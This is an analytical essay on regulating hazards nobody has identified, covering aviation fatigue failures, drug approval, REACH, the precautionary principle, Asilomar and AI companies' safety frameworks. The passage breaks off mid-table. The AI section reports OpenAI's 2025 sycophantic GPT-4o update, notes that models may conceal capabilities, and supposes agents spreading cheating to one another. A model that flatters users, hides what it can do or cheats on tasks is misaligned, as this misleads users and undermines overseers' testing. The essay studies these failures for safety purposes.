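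De Havilland, the maker of the Comet airliner, pressurised a test cabin to twice its normal working pressure to prove its strength. In 1953 it used the same cabin for a fatigue test, and the cabin lasted 16,000 simulated flights, well above the planned life of 10,000. But according to the FAA, the earlier overload had made the metal at the corners of the squarish windows more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had not been overloaded in this way, and some of them lasted only about 1,000 flights. De Havilland had tested to a higher pressure than the rules required, and this extra caution helped to hide the weakness.

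After a Comet crashed near Elba in January 1954, the airline grounded the fleet and de Havilland made changes to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". These possibilities included engine fire, gusts and fatigue in the wings. Flights resumed on March 23, and on April 8 another Comet broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people on board. De Havilland had made a serious attempt to deal with an unidentified hazard by listing everything it might be, but the list omitted the actual hazard, which was fatigue in the cabin.

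Investigators then put an ordinary Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurized its cabin until it burst, after a total of about 3,060 real and simulated flights. Although the hazard was hard to foresee, engineers could have detected it by running the same test before the first passenger flight, if they had seen a reason to use a fresh cabin. British rules have required a fresh cabin for this test since 1956.

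Downer's main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its roof at 24,000 feet over Hawaii in April 1988. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. Its designers had divided the skin into ten-inch panels separated by strips called tear straps. If the skin split, the straps were supposed to stop the crack so that one panel would flap open and let the air out safely. The designers assumed that a broken engine blade would do the worst damage, so they allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Boeing tested the design by driving blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped as expected.

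Boeing had also put half a fuselage through 150,000 simulated flights without major cracks, far more than the 89,680 flights the Aloha aircraft had made. But Boeing tested a new, dry, properly glued fuselage, and the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had faulty glue and flew in salty air. Tiny cracks formed beside many neighbouring rivets, then suddenly joined into one crack too long for the straps to stop.

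Misplaced confidence in the tear straps also weakened the inspections. According to the FAA, a special inspection programme for older aircraft left out the thin fuselage skin because experts trusted the straps to make any serious damage there obvious.

Downer's claim that the accident was neither preventable nor foreseeable seems too strong. Airlines had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970, and Boeing stopped using the design in 1972. In 1987 Boeing recommended inspecting several joints, including the one that later failed, but the FAA made inspection compulsory for only one pair. A passenger noticed a crack while boarding and said nothing. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, concluded that Aloha had enough information to find and repair the damage, and blamed the airline's maintenance. The aircraft had also flown more than its design goal of 75,000 flights, which was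 half the number Boeing simulated in its test.

Downer answers that warnings look clear only in hindsight, and that experts who trusted the straps had reason to think the cracks were tolerable. This explains why the response was mild, but not why Aloha failed to properly carry out even the inspections the FAA required. The Comet is the better example of a reasonable false belief.

The general argument doesn't depend on either case. If engineers always rely on some uncertain beliefs, a few of those beliefs will be false, and some of the false ones will cause accidents. But this shows only that epistemic accidents exist. Downer accepts that many accidents, perhaps most, come from organisational failings.

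### What learning from accidents requires

Aviation is the strongest evidence against pessimism about such accidents. Airlines carried passengers for decades while engineers were still discovering how aircraft fail, and flying became extremely safe. According to Downer's later paper, a traveller who took one random flight a day would need about 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash, which is a risk of about one in 10 million per flight.

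Much of this came from studying failures. After Aloha, US regulators required corrosion control programmes and stronger evidence from full-scale fatigue tests. The FAA has issued about 100 directives on this kind of widespread cracking, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In 1998, maintenance workers noticed cracks in a Boeing 727, took the joint apart and found a hidden 20-inch crack before it could hurt anyone.

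This is a real case of deferring some protection and later getting it. It worked under conditions that many other technologies don't meet.

People can learn from failures this way only if society as a whole survives them. When a crash kills the people on board, others can still investigate it and change the next aircraft. The evidence has to survive too. Aloha's pilots landed their damaged aircraft, so investigators could examine it. The first Comet wreck of 1954 lay in the sea, and the airline resumed Comet flights before investigators had recovered enough of it to find the cause.

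Engineers also need long service records, because rare faults take many flights to appear. Downer considers Concorde, the supersonic airliner, much less reliable than ordinary jets, despite its reputation for safety. It flew for 24 years before its only fatal crash, but only 14 entered service and they made about 50,000 flights in total. With only one crash to go on, standard statistics put the true rate anywhere between about one in 9,000 flights and one in 2 million, and even one in 2 million is five times worse than one in 10 million.

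Reactors have a similar problem. Only about 400 were operating in 2011, too few to confirm the reliability that regulators demand. Downer cites estimates that serious accidents have historically happened once every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. For 400 reactors, that would mean one every three to nine years.

The third condition is a stable design, since a lesson about one rivet pattern may be useless for another. Manufacturers put electronic flight controls and new composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Downer argues that regulators can predict a new airliner's reliability mainly because it closely resembles its predecessors. Reactors vary much more. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how different those plants were from others. Downer points out that if plants differ too much for an accident at one to be evidence about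 another, their accident-free years aren't evidence about other plants either.

Some lessons do carry over to new designs. The rule that fatigue tests need a fresh cabin applies to any pressurised aircraft. Still, the Aloha jet's roof failed from metal fatigue 34 years after the Comet crashes alerted the industry to fatigue in cabins. Manufacturers also have to keep applying what they have learned. A panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, and in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer found it ominous that such a simple, preventable error could endanger a flight.

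To keep a design stable, manufacturers have to delay or give up improvements. Downer mentions aircraft whose wings and body form a single shape, which could fly farther on less fuel, but much of what engineers know about ordinary airliners would not apply to them. Rapid progress creates the same trade-off for anyone who plans to learn from failures. Better tools may help investigators understand an accident sooner, but the lesson may no longer apply if the system has changed completely by then.

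## Regulating products before their hazards are known

Airlines and manufacturers learned about metal fatigue from aircraft that were already carrying passengers. A regulator deciding on a new kind of product has no such record. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote in 1980 that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Scholars call this problem Collingridge's dilemma.

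CFCs are an example, since whole industries depended on them before anyone knew of a reason to restrict them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct control, as the CFC manufacturers did with their advertisements. Still, late control is sometimes possible, as the eventual phase-out of CFCs showed.

According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge wanted people to favour decisions that they could correct quickly and cheaply, a remedy that did not depend on better predictions. Suppose a town needs more electricity. If it orders one huge power station and the design turns out to be flawed, it has lost ten years and most of its money. If it orders small generators a few at a time, it can stop after the third, but it gives up economies of scale. Collingridge also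 warned that planners can trap themselves. They build large plants in case demand grows, consumers get used to the plentiful supply, and the growth in demand then seems to justify the next large plant.

Regulators have four main tools for handling this dilemma. They can put the burden of proof on the seller, so that missing evidence keeps a product off the market. They can approve a product in stages, so that few people use it while evidence is scarce. They can also monitor it after release and recall it. Lawmakers have begun to apply some of these tools to AI, but drug regulators have used all four for decades.

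### A new drug's path to the market

In the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective for its intended use before selling it. After laboratory and animal studies, the company usually gives the drug to 20 to 100 people in Phase 1, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and gives a first indication of whether the drug works. In Phase 3, researchers compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in 300 to 3,000 patients. The FDA's decision is an approval gate, a point that an activity may not pass until someone has provided specified evidence of safety.

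The phases are good at finding common harms, including unexpected ones. If a drug seriously harms one person in 10, a Phase 1 trial that gives it to 50 people has a 99.5% chance of including at least one person it harms, and only about five people will be hurt.

Rare harms are much harder to find. If a drug harms one person in 10,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 patients includes no one it harms is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. If half of the patients receive a placebo, the chance rises to 86%. By the rule of three, the company would have to give the drug to about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If 5 million people then took the drug, it would harm about 500 of them.

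Seeing one case is often not enough either. Suppose the rare harm is a heart attack, and one in 100 of these patients would have had one during the trial anyway. If the drug raises the rate from 100 per 10,000 to 101, researchers would need more than 15 million patients in each half of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. By contrast, doctors can recognise a very unusual harm from a handful of cases. In 1961 two doctors independently linked thalidomide, a sedative, to limb defects they had hardly ever seen in babies before, but by then the drug had been on sale in West Germany for four years.

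Most trials are also smaller and shorter than this example. The Hospitalist reports that most pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Adding patients to trials this short would not reveal a harm that takes five years to appear.

### Harms that appear after approval

In a 2017 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues measured how often new safety problems emerge after drugs are approved. They took all 222 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010 and followed them until February 2017. According to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, 183 were conventional pharmaceuticals and 39 were biologics, which manufacturers make from living cells or organisms. The researchers counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent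 kind on a drug's label) and FDA safety communications, which alert the public to a risk.

*Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that 32% of the drugs had at least one such safety event. Half of the drugs had been on the market for more than 11.7 years by the end of the study. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. Events were more common among biologics, psychiatric drugs, drugs with accelerated approval and drugs that the FDA approved close to its decision deadline.

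Only three of the 222 drugs left the market, and a new warning often lets doctors keep using a drug for patients who still benefit from it on balance, so the 32% figure does not mean that a third of the drugs should have stayed off the market. The figure also depends on how hard people look for problems, so a regulator that neglected monitoring would have a lower one. In Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, Downing says that the number of new warnings suggests the FDA takes its job seriously after approval, but that the risks emerged four years after approval on average and many patients took the drugs in the meantime.

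Accelerated approval makes this exchange explicit, since patients with serious illnesses get a drug sooner on weaker evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took some safety action on 36 of them (69%), and for half of those 36 the first action came within 2.2 years. Most of the actions were ordinary label warnings, which Downing did not count, so the 69% is not directly comparable with Downing's 32%. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%), although the 52 had probably been on sale for less time than Downing's.

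Monitoring after approval is often less thorough than the approval process. The FDA approved 110 new drugs and biologics between 2009 and 2012 and required at least one follow-up study for 97 of them, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. But *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* found that 37 of the 110 had no required or promised new clinical study. So for at least 24 of these products, the required follow-up included no new clinical study.

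A follow-up study also needs a design that can detect new hazards. South Korea required companies to study new medicines in ordinary use, and *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed 24 of these studies. They mostly confirmed what the earlier trials had shown, which is reassuring about the medicines. But none had a comparison group, so they were poorly suited to finding something like the extra heart attack in the example above.

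Drug approval defers a risk, since regulators let patients take a drug before anyone has found its rare harms. This is easier to defend than the release of CFCs because patients can stop taking a drug, usually get the benefit as well as the risk, and have a doctor who may notice if something goes wrong. But a recall cannot help people the drug has already harmed, so a slower rollout would still reduce the damage. If 100,000 people take the drug in the example during its first year, about 10 will suffer the rare harm before anyone can act on that year's data, compared with about 500 if 5 million take it.

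### "No data, no market"

Ordinary chemicals do not go through clinical trials, and for a long time European regulators knew little about most of them. About 100,000 substances already on the European market in 1981 could stay there without new safety tests unless the authorities found a reason to ask for them. Without data on a chemical, regulators would often have no such reason.

The European Union reversed this in 2007 with a regulation called REACH, whose Article 5 is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance per year may not sell it without registering it and supplying safety data. The required data increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. The lowest tier covers hazards such as flammability and short-term toxicity, and the higher tiers add studies of long-term and reproductive effects. Existing chemicals had until 2010, 2013 or 2018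 to comply, depending mostly on their volume.

This rule is weaker than the one for drugs. Registration requires a complete file, but nobody has to agree that the substance is safe before sales begin. This lets the rule cover thousands of substances that no agency could review one by one. Tonnage is also a sensible trigger when hazards are unidentified, because the quantity on the market limits how much harm a substance can do, whatever its hazard turns out to be.

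The weakness is that companies answer a fixed list of questions. If the same rule had existed in 1930, CFCs would have passed easily, because none of the questions would have covered the stratosphere. One REACH provision relies less on knowing the harm. The EU can require special authorisation for a substance that is very persistent and builds up strongly in living tissue, even if nobody has shown that it is poisonous. The reasoning is that any harm discovered later would be very hard to undo. This provision would not have covered CFCs either, since they persist in the atmosphere but do not build up much in living things.

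### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle underlies many such rules. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

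This version rules out only one excuse for delay, and only for measures that are worth their cost. It also requires a threat that somebody has described. In 1974 it would have supported acting on Molina and Rowland's warning about ozone, but in 1930 it would have given no reason to hold back CFCs.

Stronger versions of the precautionary principle cover hazards that have not been identified. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not proceed when "potential adverse effects are not fully understood". The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

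Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions create risks of their own. If a regulator holds back a heart drug for two more years of trials, the delay protects patients from undiscovered side effects, but some patients whom the drug would have saved will die. A rule against any step that might cause serious harm forbids both approving the drug and waiting. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they attend to only some of the risks. For example, they mind losses more than missed gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign. He accepts that regulators can act without proof of harm and that even a low risk can justify regulation.

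The objection is right about the strong versions, but it has little force against Principle 15, which already includes a test of whether a measure is worth its cost. Regulators can also look for a third option when both banning a product and allowing it carry risks. Nitrites in cured meat prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, but in the 1970s scientists found that they can form compounds that cause cancer. US officials decided against a ban and in 1978 told producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of monitoring starting, nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of those compounds.

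Some defenders of precaution would add that a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release. A regulator can approve a drug next year, but nobody could remove CFCs from the atmosphere once they were released. This is a good reason to regulate persistent substances more strictly. It is less persuasive for the heart drug, because deaths during the delay can't be reversed either.

### How often precaution turns out to be unnecessary

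If precaution often targeted harmless products, that would count heavily against it. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume of case studies, searched the literature and interviewed experts for examples of unnecessary regulation, and found 88. They accepted an example as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. The list at the end of the chapter divides as follows:

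| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Damage to the ozone layer is among the alleged false alarms that turned out to be real. The four genuine false alarms were warning labels on saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, the planting of extra corn in 1971 against a crop disease that did much less damage than feared, and the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976.

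The swine flu campaign shows that a precaution can carry an unidentified hazard. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and every previous new strain had been followed by a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can be fatal, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. That meant about 400 extra cases among 40 million people, but a trial with 3,000 people would have had only about a 3% chance of including even one.

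One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Other members thought distribution would then take too long, and the vaccine for the 1957 epidemic had arrived late. Hansen and Tickner do not consider the decision obviously wrong, given what officials knew, but they conclude that anyone introducing something new on a large scale should take particular care because of "unknown unknowns". This applies to protective measures as well as products.

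The count is not enough to support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their chapter draws on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that this study labelled many uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, objected on the Cambridge Network website that the "high confidence" test is subjective and that an alarm counts only if regulators acted. A mistaken scare about the MMR vaccine lowered British vaccination rates, but it is not among the four cases because no government restricted the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort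 the cases differently.

If all 32 unsettled cases eventually proved harmless, and regulators had acted on every one, the result would be very different, with 36 false alarms against 28 real risks. The 88 cases are also not a random sample of precautionary rules. They came mostly from a few books and articles by critics of regulation, who had little way of listing the useful products that companies never developed because a rule discouraged them. The review does establish that many of the critics' favourite examples are poor ones.

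### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s, researchers in California learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* recalls the fear that *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut, might spread cancer. Nobody had seen this happen or could say how likely it was. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, called for a voluntary pause in certain experiments, which researchers widely observed. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume.

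They agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, wrote that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, but conceded that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or drink at the bench. The second also banned pipetting by mouth and required safety cabinets for procedures that throw droplets into the air. At the third, researchers wore gloves, worked in rooms with negative air pressure and used organisms that grow poorly outside the laboratory. The highest required air locks, showers on leaving and treatment of exhaust air and waste.

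The scientists did not know the actual hazards, so they assigned experiments to levels based on general features. They put combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature at the lowest level, since such combinations had presumably already occurred. They put work with DNA from warm-blooded animals at the third, because that DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Some experiments had to wait altogether, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, with genes for toxins, and with more than 10 litres of culture if the organisms could make something harmful.

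The conference's most useful idea was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Such strains offer protection whatever the added DNA turns out to do. Berg and colleagues expected them to make the experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude", but insisted that researchers test the strains rigorously before relying on them.

They described their ratings as interim, to be raised or lowered with experience, and wanted standards to be strictest at the beginning. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of such research, issued similar guidelines. Its scientists then tested one of the central fears by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially from 1979, and by the early 1980s most of these experiments needed little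 more than ordinary laboratory precautions.

This outcome suggests the early estimates were too high for most experiments. But the participants could not have known this in 1974, and the seven months between the letter and the conference did them fairly little harm, so the outcome doesn't show that the pause was a mistake.

Several circumstances made the pause workable. Only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments, and most of those in the United States depended on public money, so the NIH could later enforce the rules through its grants. No company was selling a product that relied on the technique, so nobody had to close a factory. The pause covered only particular experiments, so researchers had plenty of other work, and they could argue for ending it at an upcoming meeting. They could also use existing methods to develop the weakened strains that formed part of the protection.

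The pause was easy to reverse for a different reason. While the experiments stayed small and contained, researchers could study the hazard without exposing the public to it, and the NIH could loosen a rule by rewriting its guidelines. Tightening the rules after a harmful organism had escaped would have been far less effective, because bacteria multiply and nobody can recall them.

The participants left many questions for later. Berg and colleagues warned that large-scale use of the technique in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems, and they wanted research first on how the organisms survive in the wild. In 1982, only seven years after the conference, the FDA approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. A general pause then would have interrupted the supply of a medicine as well as research.

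## How AI developers and lawmakers treat risks outside their lists

The scientists at Asilomar sorted experiments by estimated danger and required more containment for the more dangerous ones. AI developers now do something similar with their models in documents called frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a company will keep the risks of its most capable models acceptable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The AI company Anthropic published the first framework that September, and eleven other companies have since published their own, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts.

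### How a framework works

A company starts by naming the kinds of risk it will watch for. Most companies name between two and four, such as cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. For each one, the company describes a threshold, a level of capability at which a model would become dangerous. It tests its models as it develops them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must put certain safeguards in place before releasing it or, at the highest thresholds, before developing it further.

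Suppose testers find that a new model could guide someone with little training through making a chemical weapon. The developer might then have to train the model to refuse such requests, watch for users who try to get around the refusals, and protect the model from theft.

A framework of this kind acts as an approval gate only for hazards that somebody has named. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Someone must also describe a causal pathway from the model's capability to the harm, and Meta has a similar requirement. The requirement is reasonable because testers need to know what they are testing for and could otherwise spend all their time on far-fetched scenarios, but a hazard nobody has identified can never meet it.

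### Few companies promise to look for unknown risks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a practice it did not mention and 10% on one it barely acknowledged. One researcher gave the first score on each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency across companies. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

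All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on identifying unknown risks. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks. NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve described a process for discovering kinds of risk not already on its list.

To get a better score under an earlier version of the scoring, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a company would have had to commit to open-ended testing by its own staff and by outsiders, and ensure the testers had the right expertise and enough time, resources and access to the model. OpenAI scored 3% and the other four companies scored zero. The search for unknown risks made up 20% of the marks for risk identification, which made up 25% of the total, so a company that ignored unknown risks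 could still have scored 95%.

These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, for example, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for work that a framework did not mention. They also deliberately set a demanding standard for a young industry. The low scores are therefore good evidence that companies have not committed to search for unlisted risks, but weak evidence that nobody is searching. Commitments matter because a company under pressure to release a model can quietly drop a practice that it never promised to keep.

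Companies could improve on most criteria by copying one another. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. But companies have almost no practices for handling unknown risks that others could copy.

Several companies have revised their frameworks since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, found some movement:

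| Company | What its framework contains on unknown risks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Literature reviews, expert advice, internal research, and lessons from monitoring and incidents, but no specific search for new kinds of risk before release |
| OpenAI | Red-teaming and rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| Google DeepMind | A commitment to keep assessing whether other kinds of risk may arise |
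| Meta | Exercises to work out whether new capabilities could create new risks, including workshops with experts |
| xAI | No specific process |

Meta's exercises come closest to an actual search for unknown risks. The index grades each framework as a whole, from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral, which have not published one. It does not give a new percentage for unknown risks, so readers cannot compare these versions of the frameworks directly with the earlier scores.

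Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all softened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models become too dangerous. Anthropic's 2026 revision also added public risk reports every three to six months, whether or not it releases a new model. GovAI, a research organisation, argues that it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

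### Testing, monitoring and learning from incidents

In open-ended testing, a company gives testers a model and plenty of time, but no list of failures to look for. They try unusual tasks and combinations of tools, record anything unexpected, and ask whether it could cause harm in a different setting. They can use the Good–Turing estimate to help judge how much they are missing. If they have logged 500 problems, and 40 kinds of problem appear only once, the next problem has about an 8% chance of being of a new kind. That figure covers only problems these testers could find with these methods. Carpenter and colleagues warn that the testers' imagination limits such exercises, and that a model may conceal what it can do.

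Monitoring after release, which drug regulators also rely on, can find behaviour too rare to appear in tests, but only if somebody recognises it as a problem. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, 10,000 test conversations have only about a 1% chance of showing it. If users then have 100 million conversations a day, it will happen about 100 times a day.

After an incident, investigators can work out the cause, add that pathway to the company's account of how its models could do harm, and write a test for it. If the potential harm is serious enough, the company can add a new category to its framework. The frameworks also largely lack provisions for these updates. No company scored above 10% for committing to use red-teaming findings to update its risk models.

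A new test must also measure the right thing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorts risks into known and unknown to find blind spots in safety tests. It points out that halving a model's toxicity score may not halve the harm the model does.

### An update that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the company's checks had not stopped the release.

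OpenAI had run automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on checks by experts, and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the new version. Some experts thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results over the experts' impressions.

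By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about a day.

The cause was a combination of changes that had each looked helpful when tested separately. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings in the trial before release. This is close to a common-cause failure, because a weakness in the same kind of signal affected both the training and one of the checks on it. A larger trial with the same ratings would probably have increased OpenAI's confidence without giving it better information.

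Sycophancy was also an "unknown known". OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it, staff had discussed the risk, and its researchers were studying related problems, but none of this was part of the release process. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the only evidence is an expert's judgement.

This episode supports deferring some protection, because OpenAI controlled the model, found the problem within days and could restore the old version, although that could not undo the advice users had already received. Deferral would have been far riskier if OpenAI had let people download the model, since it could not have recalled their copies.

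### Behaviour that appears only in groups

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, may behave differently when many of them work together. Carpenter and colleagues quote other researchers who warn that nobody can fully anticipate, before release, how a model will interact with a complex environment, such as one with many agents.

Cheating, for example, could spread from one agent to another. Suppose that 2% of agents cheat on a task when they work alone, but 40% do so after seeing another agent get away with it. Based on tests of single agents, we would expect about five agents in a team of 250 to cheat. If every agent in the team saw another get away with cheating, about 100 would.

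A company that tested agents one at a time would miss the difference. Such a pattern would also mean that agents' failures were no longer independent, which would make it harder to use agents to check one another, including in plans to have teams of them do safety research.

Developers could look for behaviour of this kind by testing models in the groups, and with the tools, that customers will actually use.

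### Imagining a catastrophe and pricing it

All these methods need a model, and often an incident, before they can find anything. Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to begin earlier, which they call "dark speculation". They start from an exercise that an American terrorism insurance programme gave insurers. It described a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and some radioactive caesium, exploding on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. No such attack had ever happened, but insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

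For AI, the procedure would work as follows:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, a nonprofit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe involving AI.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also follow real incidents and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the figures for imagined and real events into an estimate of the total risk.
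5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

The expected yearly loss from an imagined event is λξ, where λ (lambda) is the expected number of times it happens each year and ξ (xi) is the average loss each time. If underwriters expect a certain AI-assisted attack once in 500 years, with a loss of $50 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year. An analyst who never imagines the event might still account for a share π of this risk, and would underestimate the loss by (1 − π)λξ. If π is 20%, the analyst misses $80 million a year.

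Carpenter and colleagues want the storytellers and the underwriters to work independently, which should make the underwriters less likely to overestimate a disaster's probability because its story is gripping. They also want the stories to include what could have prevented the disaster, so that the exercise yields ideas for safeguards as well as prices. They expect the exercise to be most valuable early on, before analysts who rely on experience have caught up.

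However, the probabilities will be hard to interpret. A bomb will almost certainly never go off on that exact corner at that exact time, so the underwriters have to treat the story as an example of some wider class of attacks. Their estimate will be much lower for one city than for all the country's cities combined, and they cannot tell from the story alone which is right. They also have no real losses to check their estimates against.

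The method cannot cover events that nobody imagines, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. They add that people who have worked through many scenarios may become too confident that few others remain. The choice of who writes the scenarios matters at least as much as the number written. A panel of refrigeration engineers in 1930 would probably have written good scenarios about leaks, fires and poisonings, but including a few atmospheric chemists would have improved the panel's chances of foreseeing damage to the atmosphere.

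A more basic difficulty is deciding which uses of a system to consider. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk management normally begins with a product's intended use. A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use, and what it can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and which other systems it works with. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

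Ziosi and colleagues separate problems on which experts have not yet agreed from problems with an agreed solution that companies have not put into practice. The sycophancy update was closer to the second kind, since OpenAI already knew what behaviour it wanted to avoid. How much open-ended testing is enough seems to be a problem of the first kind. Ziosi and colleagues also caution that a topic may have few listed problems because people do not yet understand it well enough to describe them.

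### What the laws could reveal

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose large-scale risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework. The code lists four risks that every signatory must assess, but it also requires a process for identifying others. Signatories' evaluations must include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, and signatories must monitor their models after release. Their limits on acceptable risk must include a safety margin for uncertainty.

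American state laws focus more on risks that people can already describe. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a definition of catastrophic risk, which the Future of Life Institute quotes. The risk must be "foreseeable and material" and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of several listed things. This definition would exclude unidentified hazards, because they are not foreseeable, at least to the company. It would also exclude many slow harms, such as ozone depletion, which was worldwide and very serious but was not a single incident.

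Even so, some provisions could bring an unlisted risk to light:

| Rules | Provisions that could reveal an unlisted risk |
|---|---|
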